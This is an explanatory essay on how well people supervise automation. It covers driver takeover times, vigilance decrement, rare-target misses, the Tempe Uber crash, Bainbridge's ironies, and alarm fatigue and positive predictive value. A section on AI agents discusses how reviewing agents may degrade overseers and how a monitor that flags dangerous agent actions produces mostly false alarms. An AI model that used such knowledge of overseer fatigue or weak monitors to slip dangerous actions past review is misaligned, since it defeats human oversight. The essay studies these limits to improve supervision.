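Danger can keep growing after the driver takes over. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected data on 16,446 takeovers on the road by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars. Many of these takeovers happened without any request. They measured time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit the vehicle ahead if neither changed speed. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum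 time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before.

Part of this comes from how the events were selected, since a closing gap keeps shrinking until the brakes take effect. The timing is more informative. In events with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off, so a safety assessment that stops when the driver first touches the pedal would miss the most dangerous moment. These drivers were using Level 2 automation and were supposed to be watching the road.

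Steering takes even longer to settle. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues studied 37 drivers in a simulator at about 70 mph. The automation switched off every six minutes on one drive, and on another when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds or more. On both drives, drivers made few steering corrections for the first ten seconds or so, then a burst of them, and their steering settled after 35 to 40 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 1.25 kilometres in 40 seconds.

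Nothing on the road required a quick manoeuvre at those moments, so drivers could ease back into control. The 40 seconds therefore does not measure how soon a driver can avoid an obstacle. It does suggest that a driver who has just taken over would have trouble handling a second problem, such as a narrow lane through the roadworks that prompted the request. Drivers corrected their steering more actively when the switch-off was predictable, which is a reason to warn them well before a motorway exit or the end of the automated stretch.

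### After sleep

Level 3 drivers are supposed to stay awake, but it is easy to doze off in a car that needs no attention. In a simulator study, *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021) let 31 drivers fall asleep, confirmed from their brain activity that they were asleep, and tested them 15 seconds after they woke. The drivers made more errors than when they were alert. Their lane keeping was badly impaired for the first three minutes, and their speed was less steady for at least ten.

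Without a deadline, drivers take much longer than 15 seconds to take over. In *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode* (Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues, 2025), drivers who had napped took an average of one and a half minutes after the alarm to switch off the automation, and the longest time was about three and a half minutes. Only nine people took part, in 33 drives, and because they had no deadline, their times again reflect motivation as well as ability. *Resync* (2021), a paper about waking the occupants of automated cars, cites research by Wörle's group in which sleep slowed reactions by about three seconds and 60 seconds was enough for a takeover.

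Even the better of these results is well over the ten seconds in Regulation 157, so a design cannot rely on a driver who may be asleep to take over in time.

### How much time to allow

Designers can respond to all this variation by adding a margin. Liang and colleagues call it the takeover buffer:

lead time = expected takeover time + takeover buffer

Liang and colleagues reviewed experiments in which researchers recommended lead times of 5 to 15 seconds. The buffer, which is the lead time minus the average takeover time, averaged 6.0 seconds, while takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds. They conclude that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time. In the 2025 preprint of their review, they had expected the best buffer to be "a small positive number".

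Even the larger figure may be too small. In 8 of the 11 experiments in their table, the researchers recommended the longest lead time they had tested, so they could not tell whether a longer one would be better. The lead time also has to leave slow drivers enough time for the manoeuvre after they take over. If takeover times have a mean of 2.65 seconds and the same spread as in the log-normal example, the slowest 1% of drivers take more than 7.1 seconds. The average lead time of 8.65 seconds would leave them at most about 1.5 seconds to avoid the obstacle. A car travelling at 120 km/h covers about 50 metres in that time, which is less than it needs to stop.

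Liang and colleagues expect results to worsen when the lead time is too long, partly because a driver who sees nothing wrong may dismiss an early request as a false alarm. They therefore favour an adaptive lead time, which the car would set based on the traffic, the driver's posture and where the driver is looking. This would help only if the car can predict which drivers will be slow to take over, such as one with a laptop on their knees, and detects the problem early enough to give them more time. In her dissertation, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2026), Liang limits the idea to planned situations, such as the end of an automated stretch of motorway. She writes that the car needs its own fallback when something suddenly blocks the lane.

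### From simulators to roads

Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between simple and elaborate simulators, but this does not show that either kind matches real driving. They expect the direction of an effect to carry over to real roads better than its exact size in seconds. The finding that holding a phone slows takeover is therefore safer to use than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds.

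Simulator studies could underestimate or overestimate how quickly drivers take over on real roads. Nobody gets hurt in a simulated crash, so drivers may hurry less than they would on a motorway. But participants know that researchers are testing them and that something will probably happen, and most get practice. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions. Even in the BMW experiment, where each driver faced only one emergency, everyone had learnt to recognise the request shortly beforehand.

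In *Driver visual attention before and after take-over requests in conditional automation* (2021), Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten tested 30 drivers on public roads in a "Wizard of Oz" car, which seems automated to the participant but is driven by a concealed person. Each driver received four takeover requests and had to press two buttons on the steering wheel to switch the automation off. A later paper by Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues, *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (2023), reports that every participant did so within ten seconds. Drivers' responses were more strongly associated with where they were looking when the request came than with how many requests they had already received.

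This is good evidence that alert volunteers can answer a request in real traffic. It is weaker evidence about rare failures, because a random group of 30 drivers has a 74% chance of including nobody from the slowest 1%. Pressing two buttons is also a different response from steering or braking, so the result is not directly comparable with the simulator averages.

Takeovers during tests of self-driving cars in California look faster. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 of them, which took 1.14 seconds on average, with averages for the four manufacturers ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Test drivers are paid to watch the road and expect the system to fail, so their times indicate what a prepared person can do. A Level 3 car, by contrast, lets its driver stop watching the road while the system drives.

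An owner's first real takeover request may come after weeks of trouble-free driving. Experiments that issue a request every few minutes don't reproduce this situation. Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first, which suggests that the published average times are too short for an owner's first request. If the mean in the log-normal example is raised by one second and the spread widened in proportion, the 99th percentile rises from 8.1 to 10.7 seconds, and the share of drivers who need more than ten seconds rises from 1 in 370 to 1 in 68. Surprise could add more time, since drivers who could anticipate a request were about half a second faster.

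Manufacturers could replace such guesses with evidence if they published how drivers responded to every takeover request in customers' cars, including the requests that nobody answered. However, few new cases are likely because Level 3 cars are disappearing from sale.

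## Whether people notice a failure nobody announces

A car can issue a takeover request only if it detects the problem. In December 2022, a car driving under a Level 2 system hit an engineering vehicle at roadworks on an urban expressway. It was 11 p.m., but the weather was clear, the streetlights were on, and cones, signs and tail lights marked the site. According to *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), the car braked and steered only as it approached the roadworks, and it gave the driver no warning or takeover prompt. Takeover times measured from a request don't apply to a case like this, because the driver had to notice without a prompt that the car was not going to stop.

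### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searched for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he published his first major results in 1948.

In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes Mackworth's test. A pointer moved around a blank white face, one step every second, and the participant had to report when it occasionally skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, so about 1% of the movements were signals.

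People reported fewer of the skips as time passed, a decline that psychologists call the vigilance decrement. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter written for the US National Research Council, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review, reproduces curves from three laboratories. In one, detection falls from about 85% to 75%, which means the share of signals missed rises from about 15% to 25%. In the other two, detection starts at around 70% and ends just above 50%.

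Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. A half-hour break after the first 30 minutes restored performance completely. In another version, participants waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but they improved sharply once it came. A second display, which told participants when to expect more signals, had no effect. The 2025 review describes a 1958 experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes also greatly reduced the decline.

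### Boredom or strain

One explanation for the decrement is understimulation, in which so little happens that the watcher becomes less alert and their attention drifts. The rival explanation is mental strain, in which the effort of looking continuously for something rare uses up mental capacity faster than the watcher can recover it.

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), argue that people miss signals because watching for them is a strain. People who have just done a vigilance task rate it as mentally demanding, even though they may seem to have had almost nothing to do, and Grier (2003) adds that it can be highly stressful. People also detect fewer signals when the harmless events between them come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. Too little stimulation does not easily explain this result.

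But Mackworth's telephone message is hard to reconcile with the strain account, since a few words of encouragement should not restore a capacity that someone has used up. A high workload rating might also reflect the effort of fighting boredom. Helton and Russell (2015) mention researchers who have tried to combine the two explanations. This seems sensible because vigilance tasks make people both more distressed and less engaged.

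The dispute matters for how a supervisor's job is designed. If supervisors are understimulated, giving them more to do should help, but if they are strained, it should make things worse. Experimental results have been mixed. In one experiment, people had to watch three displays, and their performance declined almost from the first signal. In others, people watched 6 to 36 sources for several hours, and their performance declined little or not at all, though they missed many signals throughout. Both explanations support giving supervisors regular breaks rather than asking one person to watch for hours without one.

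Researchers also disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory separates two reasons for missing a signal. *Sensitivity* is how well the watcher can tell signals from harmless events, and the *criterion* is how much evidence they want before they report one. With *H* for the share of signals reported and *F* for the share of harmless events wrongly reported, the usual measures are

sensitivity: *d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

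criterion: *c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

where z converts a proportion into a distance along the bell curve, in standard deviations. In 1963, one pair of researchers found that time on watch made people more cautious about reporting signals, and another pair found that it reduced their sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* raises a third possibility. Someone who looks away or daydreams reports fewer signals and makes fewer false reports, and in the data this resembles a mixture of the other two. A supervisor who saw something odd and let it pass needs different help from one who wasn't looking.

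### The rarer the failure, the easier it is to miss

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, however long they have been watching. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this prevalence effect in 2005 with images somewhat like airport baggage scans. Observers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), found the same pattern when people looked for a tool among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and food. The first three columns of the table give their results for ten observers, and the other columns are calculated from those three.

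| Images with a target | Targets missed | False alarms | Sensitivity *d*′ | Criterion *c* | Missed targets per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 | 50 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 | 19 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 | 6 |

Sensitivity hardly changes, so the observers could apparently tell a tool from a toy equally well in all three conditions, but they became more reluctant to answer "yes". The figures are rough, because the 0.06% represents only about six false alarms. The last column is mildly reassuring about better automation, since fewer failures still mean fewer missed failures. But between the first row and the last, targets become 25 times rarer while missed targets become only eight times rarer. An assessor who measures the share of failures a supervisor catches when failures are common, and assumes the same share when they are rare, will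 overestimate how many of the rare failures the supervisor catches.

The effect may be larger for very rare targets. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The two groups contained different items, so some of the difference may come from how easy the items were to recognise.

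Most attempts to remove the effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several: showing searchers which parts of the image they had not looked at, filming them, splitting the image into two halves, and making them wait before answering. Fleck and Mitroff had more success when they let another ten observers reverse their previous answer. These observers missed only 10% of the rarest targets, because many of the original misses came from pressing "absent" just before recognising the tool. This is a good argument for an undo button, though it probably applies best to quick, repetitive decisions, since observers took less than three seconds per image. An undo button would not help a driver who realises too late that the car will not brake.

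Becker and colleagues added 50 extra images to a search task, each containing a target, and told people afterwards where it was. In one of their experiments, this raised detection of the ordinary targets from 68% to about 76%. However, when people were searching for two letters and only one of them appeared in the extra images, they got no better at finding the other. Training supervisors on familiar failures may therefore do little to help them notice unfamiliar ones, including those nobody has anticipated.

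Why people miss rare targets more often is still in dispute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search 1,420 images each and asked them after one in four images whether they had been thinking about something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and mind wandering explained the results better than the rarity of the targets did. But in the statistical model that best fitted the missed targets, rarity did not increase mind wandering. Without that link, mind wandering cannot explain why rare targets are harder to find. Dewis and colleagues conclude, more cautiously than their title suggests, that rarity probably increases mind wandering and also has some direct effect.

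Evidence about professionals is conflicting. Becker and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists and airport screeners missed more targets when targets were rare, while Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology study that found no significant effect.

### Looking at the obstacle and hitting it

The radar operators and baggage searchers knew that nobody else would report the target, but the driver of an automated car may see an obstacle clearly and still rely on the car to avoid it.

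Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested this on a track in Sweden. Drivers sat in a Volvo that followed another car at up to 70 km/h and appeared to drive itself almost flawlessly. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved to reveal either a filled garbage bag or a stationary inflatable car, about 60 metres and three seconds ahead. The Volvo neither braked nor warned the driver. Drivers had just under two seconds to start braking hard, but they could also steer around the obstacle because there was no other traffic.

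Of the 76 drivers who faced an unannounced failure, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle with their eyes on it. All 76 had been told that the car had limitations and that they must supervise it. In one experiment, 16 drivers read a two-page manual, and 5 (31%) crashed. In the other, 60 drivers had classroom training with examples of what the car could not handle, and 16 (27%) crashed. More thorough instruction does not appear to have helped much.

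In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed the same 76 drivers. Requiring some of them to keep their hands on the wheel neither made them respond sooner nor prevented crashes. Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, and all reported high trust in it. Drivers rated their trust after the event, so the experience may have influenced their ratings, but the video recordings also show that high-trust drivers generally responded later or not at all.

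The drivers were all Volvo employees, who may trust a Volvo more than other people do. They also knew they were on a test track, and some said that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. The 28% is therefore a poor guide to how many drivers would crash on a public road. The result is still good evidence that watching the road is not enough to prevent a crash, because the drivers who crashed had the object in view and took no effective action.

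### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and take over if the automation failed. Investigators later found that the operator had been watching television on her phone, according to the 2023 article *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*.

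The NTSB found that the car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, and failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms, so the operator heard no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down for most of the final six seconds and looked up about one second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked afterwards.

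At about 44 mph, a car needs some 24 metres to stop under hard braking, so the driver has to start braking about 1.2 seconds before impact. When the operator looked up, it was too late to stop, though she might have slowed down. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It blamed her failure to watch the road, but also criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency that reliable automation encourages. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one a few months earlier, and it rarely checked the recordings from the camera facing the operator.

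### What driver monitoring can check

Someone checking that camera live, or a computer tracking the operator's eyes, could have warned her long before Herzberg stepped into the road. Victor and colleagues provide evidence that such warnings work. In an earlier experiment without them, 11 of 30 drivers looked away for more than eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared, though the car braked by itself that time. In the next experiment, a warning came after about three and a half seconds of looking away, and none of the 16 drivers looked away for as long as eight seconds.

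Sensors that check for hands on the wheel are less convincing, partly because they can be wrong. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024), Tesla drivers describe being warned to hold the wheel when they were already holding it. On the Swedish track, the hands-on-wheel rule made no difference even when drivers obeyed it.

Neither kind of monitoring measures whether the driver expects the car to act. In a 2026 simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers using hands-off automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later than those driving manually and came closer to a collision. The study found only one significant difference in when drivers first looked at a hazard, which its authors suspect was due to chance. A camera that tracked only their eyes would have missed most of the problem. Part of the delay may be the time needed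 to return their hands to the wheel, but most manual drivers had also begun to respond before the hazard forced them to.

A driver's glances over a longer period may reveal more. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a further analysis of how the Swedish drivers behaved before the obstacle appeared. Crashing was associated with low attention to the road, slow responses to reminders and, surprisingly, staring too fixedly at the road ahead. A monitoring system could watch for all three, but it would still miss some drivers who would crash, and nobody knows how many false warnings it would give.

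Another approach reverses the roles. de Winter and colleagues put 91 people in a driving simulator to study a system in which the person drives and the automation takes over only when an eye tracker detects distraction. The driver stays in practice and has no automation to trust until they look away. Victor and colleagues propose a stricter rule, that a car should either not depend on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver has to share the driving. Cars that steer smoothly for half an hour with no help from the driver meet neither condition.

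### Bainbridge's irony

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task partly because people are unreliable, but leave people to handle whatever the automation cannot. An operator who no longer does the work gets out of practice and knows less about the current state of the plant or aircraft, which they would have learned by controlling it. When the automation fails, this operator has to handle a situation that was too difficult for the designers to automate, with less skill and information than someone who had been in control throughout.

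Better automation makes this problem worse because the operator practises less and the remaining failures are rarer and stranger. A meta-analysis of 18 studies, cited by Victor and colleagues, supports much of this argument. More automation improved routine performance, but operators knew less about what was going on and had more difficulty recovering when something went wrong.

Less automation is not always safer. An automated system that fails a hundred times less often could cause less harm overall, even if its operator catches only half as large a share of the failures. It is a mistake to assess the automation and the operator separately, because the operator's ability changes as the automation improves. A better display can help operators stay aware of what the system is doing, but they can keep their skill only by using it, which may mean switching the automation off regularly.

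### Do AI agents weaken their supervisors?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that Bainbridge's irony applies to AI agents and that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than a person can review them. The user checks less thoroughly, practises the underlying work less, and gradually loses the ability to spot the agent's mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may then train agents on tired users' approvals, which would reward confident summaries that are easy to accept.

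The evidence they cite varies in how directly it concerns people supervising agents.

| Claim | Evidence | Does it come from people supervising agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers take shortcuts | Experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests | Yes |
| Reviewers struggle to stay engaged | Developers' own accounts of tedious checking | Yes, but only self-reports |
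| Using AI weakens critical thinking | Studies of AI use, including one that found lower brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model | Mostly not |
| People lose track of what an automated system is doing | Decades of research on earlier automation | No |
| Training on careless approvals makes agents harder to supervise | Reasoning about how developers train models | No |

The first two rows suggest that supervision of agents is often poor, but they don't show the central claim, that supervising agents makes people worse at it. Developers might have taken the same shortcuts on their first day. The people in the essay study were using AI to do a task, not checking its work, and brain connectivity doesn't measure whether someone can find a mistake.

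Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is still unfolding. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first point is a good reason to expect agents to be harder to supervise, but it doesn't show whether people get better or worse at supervising them with experience.

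Testing this would mean giving developers code with known mistakes, having some of them work with agents for several months, then retesting everyone on similar code without assistance. If those who had used agents found fewer mistakes than before, and the others did not, Mitchell and colleagues would have the evidence they need. Experiments that hide dangerous commands among routine approval prompts already measure whether supervisors notice them, but a single session cannot show whether months of supervision have made people worse at noticing. Until someone runs the longer study, an organisation that relies on experienced staff to catch an agent's mistakes has reason to keep checking that they still can.

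## How false alarms change the response to true ones

A detector can alert supervisors to failures they would otherwise have to notice on their own. But detectors also go off when nothing is wrong, and after many alarms that needed no action, supervisors may respond to later ones, including true ones, more slowly, more weakly or not at all, which is called alarm fatigue.

### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

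Suppose an AI agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. A detector flags 90% of the dangerous actions and 5% of the safe ones.

1. There are 100 dangerous actions. The detector flags 90 and misses 10.
2. There are 99,900 safe actions. The detector flags 5% of them, or 4,995.
3. The supervisor therefore gets 90 + 4,995 = 5,085 alarms, and only 90 of these, or 1.8%, are real.

The share of alarms that point to a real problem is the positive predictive value (PPV). If a proportion *p* of actions is dangerous, and the detector flags a proportion *h* of the dangerous actions and *f* of the safe ones, then

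PPV = *hp* / [*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

The PPV is low because safe actions outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on safe actions produces thousands of false alarms. Catching every dangerous action would still leave the PPV just under 2%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% instead would raise it to 15%.

Running the detector only on actions that could be dangerous also helps. Suppose all 100 dangerous actions are among the 5,000 that delete, send or pay for something. If the detector is equally accurate on those 5,000, checking them alone gives 90 true alarms and 245 false ones, a PPV of 27%.

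Many detectors score each action and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more dangerous actions. The table shows this trade-off for the same 100,000 actions, assuming the scores of safe and dangerous actions follow bell curves of equal width.

| Dangerous actions caught | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions flagged | PPV |
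|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | about 27,400 | 0.4% |
| 90 | 10 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 70 | 30 | about 810 | 8% |
| 50 | 50 | about 170 | 23% |
| 30 | 70 | about 28 | 52% |

For half of its alarms to be real, this detector has to miss 70% of the dangerous actions. Increasing the share of real alarms without missing more dangerous actions would require a better detector or a higher proportion of dangerous actions among those it checks.

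A low PPV can be worth tolerating. If checking an alarm takes a minute, a supervisor with a PPV of 1.8% spends just under an hour for each dangerous action caught, which is time well spent if the action would have destroyed a customer database. But all 5,085 checks take 85 hours, and the estimate of an hour per catch holds only if the supervisor examines the last alarm as carefully as the first.

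### Three causes of alarm fatigue

Alarms that need no action can weaken a supervisor's responses in three ways. *Habituation* is getting used to a repeated signal, the way people stop noticing a ticking clock. *Discounting* is deciding that a detector's alarms deserve less effort because it is usually wrong. *Overload* is having more alarms than there is time to answer.

| Cause | Responses get worse with | Would they get worse if every alarm were true? | Remedy |
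|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | More repetitions of the same signal | Yes | Use the signal less often, or vary it |
| Discounting | A larger share of false alarms | No | Raise the PPV, or let people check alarms quickly |
| Overload | More alarms per hour, or more other work | Yes | Reduce or rank the alarms, or add staff |

A remedy for one cause may not help with another. A new alarm sound might get the attention of someone who is used to the old one, but someone who distrusts the detector will soon distrust the new sound too. Switching off half the alarms at random would relieve overload, but it would leave the PPV unchanged and lose half the true alarms.

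People should also recover differently from each effect. Overload ends when the queue clears, and habituation usually fades after a break. Discounting lasts until people have reason to believe the detector has improved. Much of the field evidence on habituation and overload comes from studies of hospital wards and browser warnings, while the classic laboratory experiments mostly concern discounting.

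### How people respond to unreliable alarms

*Cry Wolf* (1984), by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, describes experiments on what he called the false alarm effect. He threatened volunteers with an electric shock, cancelled the threat and later threatened them again. They showed less fear the second time. Other experiments in the book varied the spacing of the warnings, the probability of the threat and the time people had to protect themselves. Later researchers call slow or missing responses after false alarms the "cry-wolf effect", but reduced fear does not necessarily lead to inaction. A second threat is also more familiar and less credible than the first, so the weaker fear could come from habituation as well as disbelief.

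In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a task that demanded mental effort and physical coordination, and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern called "probability matching". The others answered all of the alarms or none.

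Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. With a PPV of 75%, answering every alarm is right 75% of the time, while answering a random three-quarters of them is right only 62.5% (0.75² + 0.25²) and leaves a quarter of the real problems unanswered. With a PPV of 25%, matching leaves three-quarters of the real problems unanswered.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) found all-or-nothing behaviour to be more common in the first of its four experiments. The experiments, with 256 students in all, simulated quality control in a chemical plant. When a red light signalled a faulty container, the student had five seconds to send it for rework or let it pass, while also doing mental arithmetic to order supplies. The detector always caught 80% of the faulty containers and flagged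 40% of the good ones. The researchers raised the PPV from 10% to 90% solely by raising the share of faulty containers from about 5% to 82%.

In this first experiment, the students could not check whether an alarm was true. Those whose alarms had a PPV of 70% or 90% came to answer almost all of them, while those whose alarms had a PPV of 10% soon answered only about 16%. Of the 35 students whose alarms had a PPV of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 answered some of them and 3 answered them all.

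Ignoring these alarms was sensible because a correct decision earned the students two points and a wrong one lost them two, so answering an alarm that was probably false lost points on average. The same behaviour would be dangerous in a plant where a missed fault does much more harm than an unnecessary repair. For such places, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring staff to respond to every alarm they cannot check, as airlines already do for the cockpit system that warns of mid-air collisions.

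False alarms may slow people's responses only when most alarms are false. In a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues, which Manzey and colleagues summarise, people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of the alarms were true, but were clearly slower at 25%.

### Letting people check an alarm

In the second chemical plant experiment, 80 new students could open an image that always showed whether the container was faulty. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they could not do the arithmetic. Hardly anyone now ignored the alarms. Even with a PPV of 10%, when about nine in ten alarms were false, the students checked most of them and made the right decision 98% of the time.

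Across all groups, students ignored fewer alarms in the second half of the session than in the first. Habituation would have made them ignore more, though the session was probably too short to rule it out over months of work. The checks also took time from the other task. Students whose alarms had a PPV of 50% or less completed about 61 supply orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

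Making each check take 14 seconds changed little, and only 3 of 60 students ignored more than 80% of the alarms. Giving another 60 students a third task had a larger effect. Students whose alarms had a PPV of 10% ignored most of them, but those whose alarms had a PPV of 30% still checked more than they ignored. The extra work therefore brought back the cry-wolf effect mainly for the least reliable alarms, which suggests that busy people save time by checking fewer of the alarms they trust least. In such cases discounting and overload act together, and reducing either might help.

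A supervisor who can read a flagged command before allowing it is like the students who could check. But the lowest PPV in these experiments, 10%, is more than five times the PPV in the AI agent example. The students' image also showed for certain whether the alarm was true, whereas a command can look harmless to someone who doesn't know what depends on the file it deletes.

### Trusting the silence between alarms

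A warning system is also useful when it is silent, because people can get on with other work. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) suggested that trust in a warning system consists of *compliance*, which is acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance*, which is assuming that all is well when it doesn't. In his experiment, students judged items in a simulated production plant with the help of a warning indicator. They partly adjusted to how informative the warnings were, but kept responding to uninformative ones throughout. They found these hardest to ignore when they were part of the display being judged.

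If compliance and reliance are independent, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed problems should reduce only reliance. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. They used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge for failures (readings outside its safe range), which occurred in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no aid, another had a perfect one, and the other two had aids that were right 60% of the time. One of these aids announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, while the other gave no false alarms but announced only 8 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of mistake to expect.

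After a true alarm, students with the perfect aid responded in 0.41 seconds, and those whose aid missed failures took 0.37 seconds. Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds, even longer than the 0.91 seconds students without an aid took to report the same failures. They still agreed with 93% of the true alarms but only 35% of the false ones, so they had probably checked the gauge before answering. In this case, the cry-wolf effect was mostly a slower response. An extra second matters little to most plant operators, but it could cause a crash if a driver has only three seconds to act.

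False alarms also reduced reliance. This aid never missed a failure, so its silence always meant that nothing had failed. Yet when it was silent, these students tracked the target less accurately than those with the perfect aid, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more readily than misses, and may conclude that the aid is generally unreliable. With only about eight students in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain. In the first chemical plant experiment, by contrast, Manzey and colleagues found that false alarms did not make students doubt the green light.

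More false alarms can improve the overall result if they come with fewer misses. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had student pilots do a tracking task similar to flying while an alert warned them of possible collisions. Lowering the alert's threshold raised its hit rate from 78% to 91% and its false alarm rate from 29% to 47%. The pilots complied less readily, but they judged conflicts more accurately and tracked better. The lower threshold did little harm because more than half of the approaching aircraft posed a real conflict, so the share of alerts that were correct (the PPV) fell only from 78% to 72%. When danger is rare, the same change produces many more false alarms for each true one.

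Some designers use a graded alarm, which separates probable dangers from possible ones. Manzey and colleagues cite evidence that it improves decisions when people have no other information. Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from adding a "maybe" level to their alert, perhaps because the pilots could already see the traffic.

### Are aids below 70% reliability worse than none?

To find when an unreliable aid does more harm than good, Wickens and Dixon (2007) collected 35 results from earlier experiments that compared people using an imperfect aid with people doing the same task unaided. The benefit shrank as the aid became less reliable, and disappeared at about 70% reliability. Below that, people generally did worse than they would have without the aid.

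Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) analyzed 12 studies more rigorously for the FAA in *Separation Management*. They estimated that aids go from harmful to helpful at 65% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. An aid that is right half the time could therefore help or harm.

A bigger problem with the 70% rule is that it defines "reliability" as the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct, including every time it correctly raises no alarm. The detector in the AI agent example is right about 95% of the time, although 98% of its alarms are false. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time and catch nothing, yet a designer who applied the rule would approve both.

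Rein and colleagues ran into this problem when they assessed a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The tool's reliability was above the top of the confidence interval when they counted all of its correct silences, and below the bottom when they counted none. They also found no statistically reliable relationship between PPV and the benefit of an aid. The 70% figure is therefore little help in judging how many false alarms a supervisor will tolerate. In the gauge experiment, for example, both imperfect aids were right 60% of the time, but only the one that gave false alarms made people perform clearly worse than they did with no aid.

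### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and studies disagree about whether this makes people ignore them. Simmons and Sutter reported in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. But in surveys of more than 4,000 residents of the south-eastern United States, published in 2019, Lim, Liu and Egnoto found that a county's false alarm rate did not predict whether people said they took protective action.

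Both results could be correct, since people may say they would shelter and then not do it. Unmeasured differences between areas could also explain some of the deaths that Simmons and Sutter studied. In Lim and colleagues' surveys, residents' estimates of the false alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate in their county, and people can discount warnings only based on what they believe about them. If a tornado strikes one town in the warned area, forecasters count the warning as correct, but residents of the next town may remember it as false.

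### Air traffic controllers

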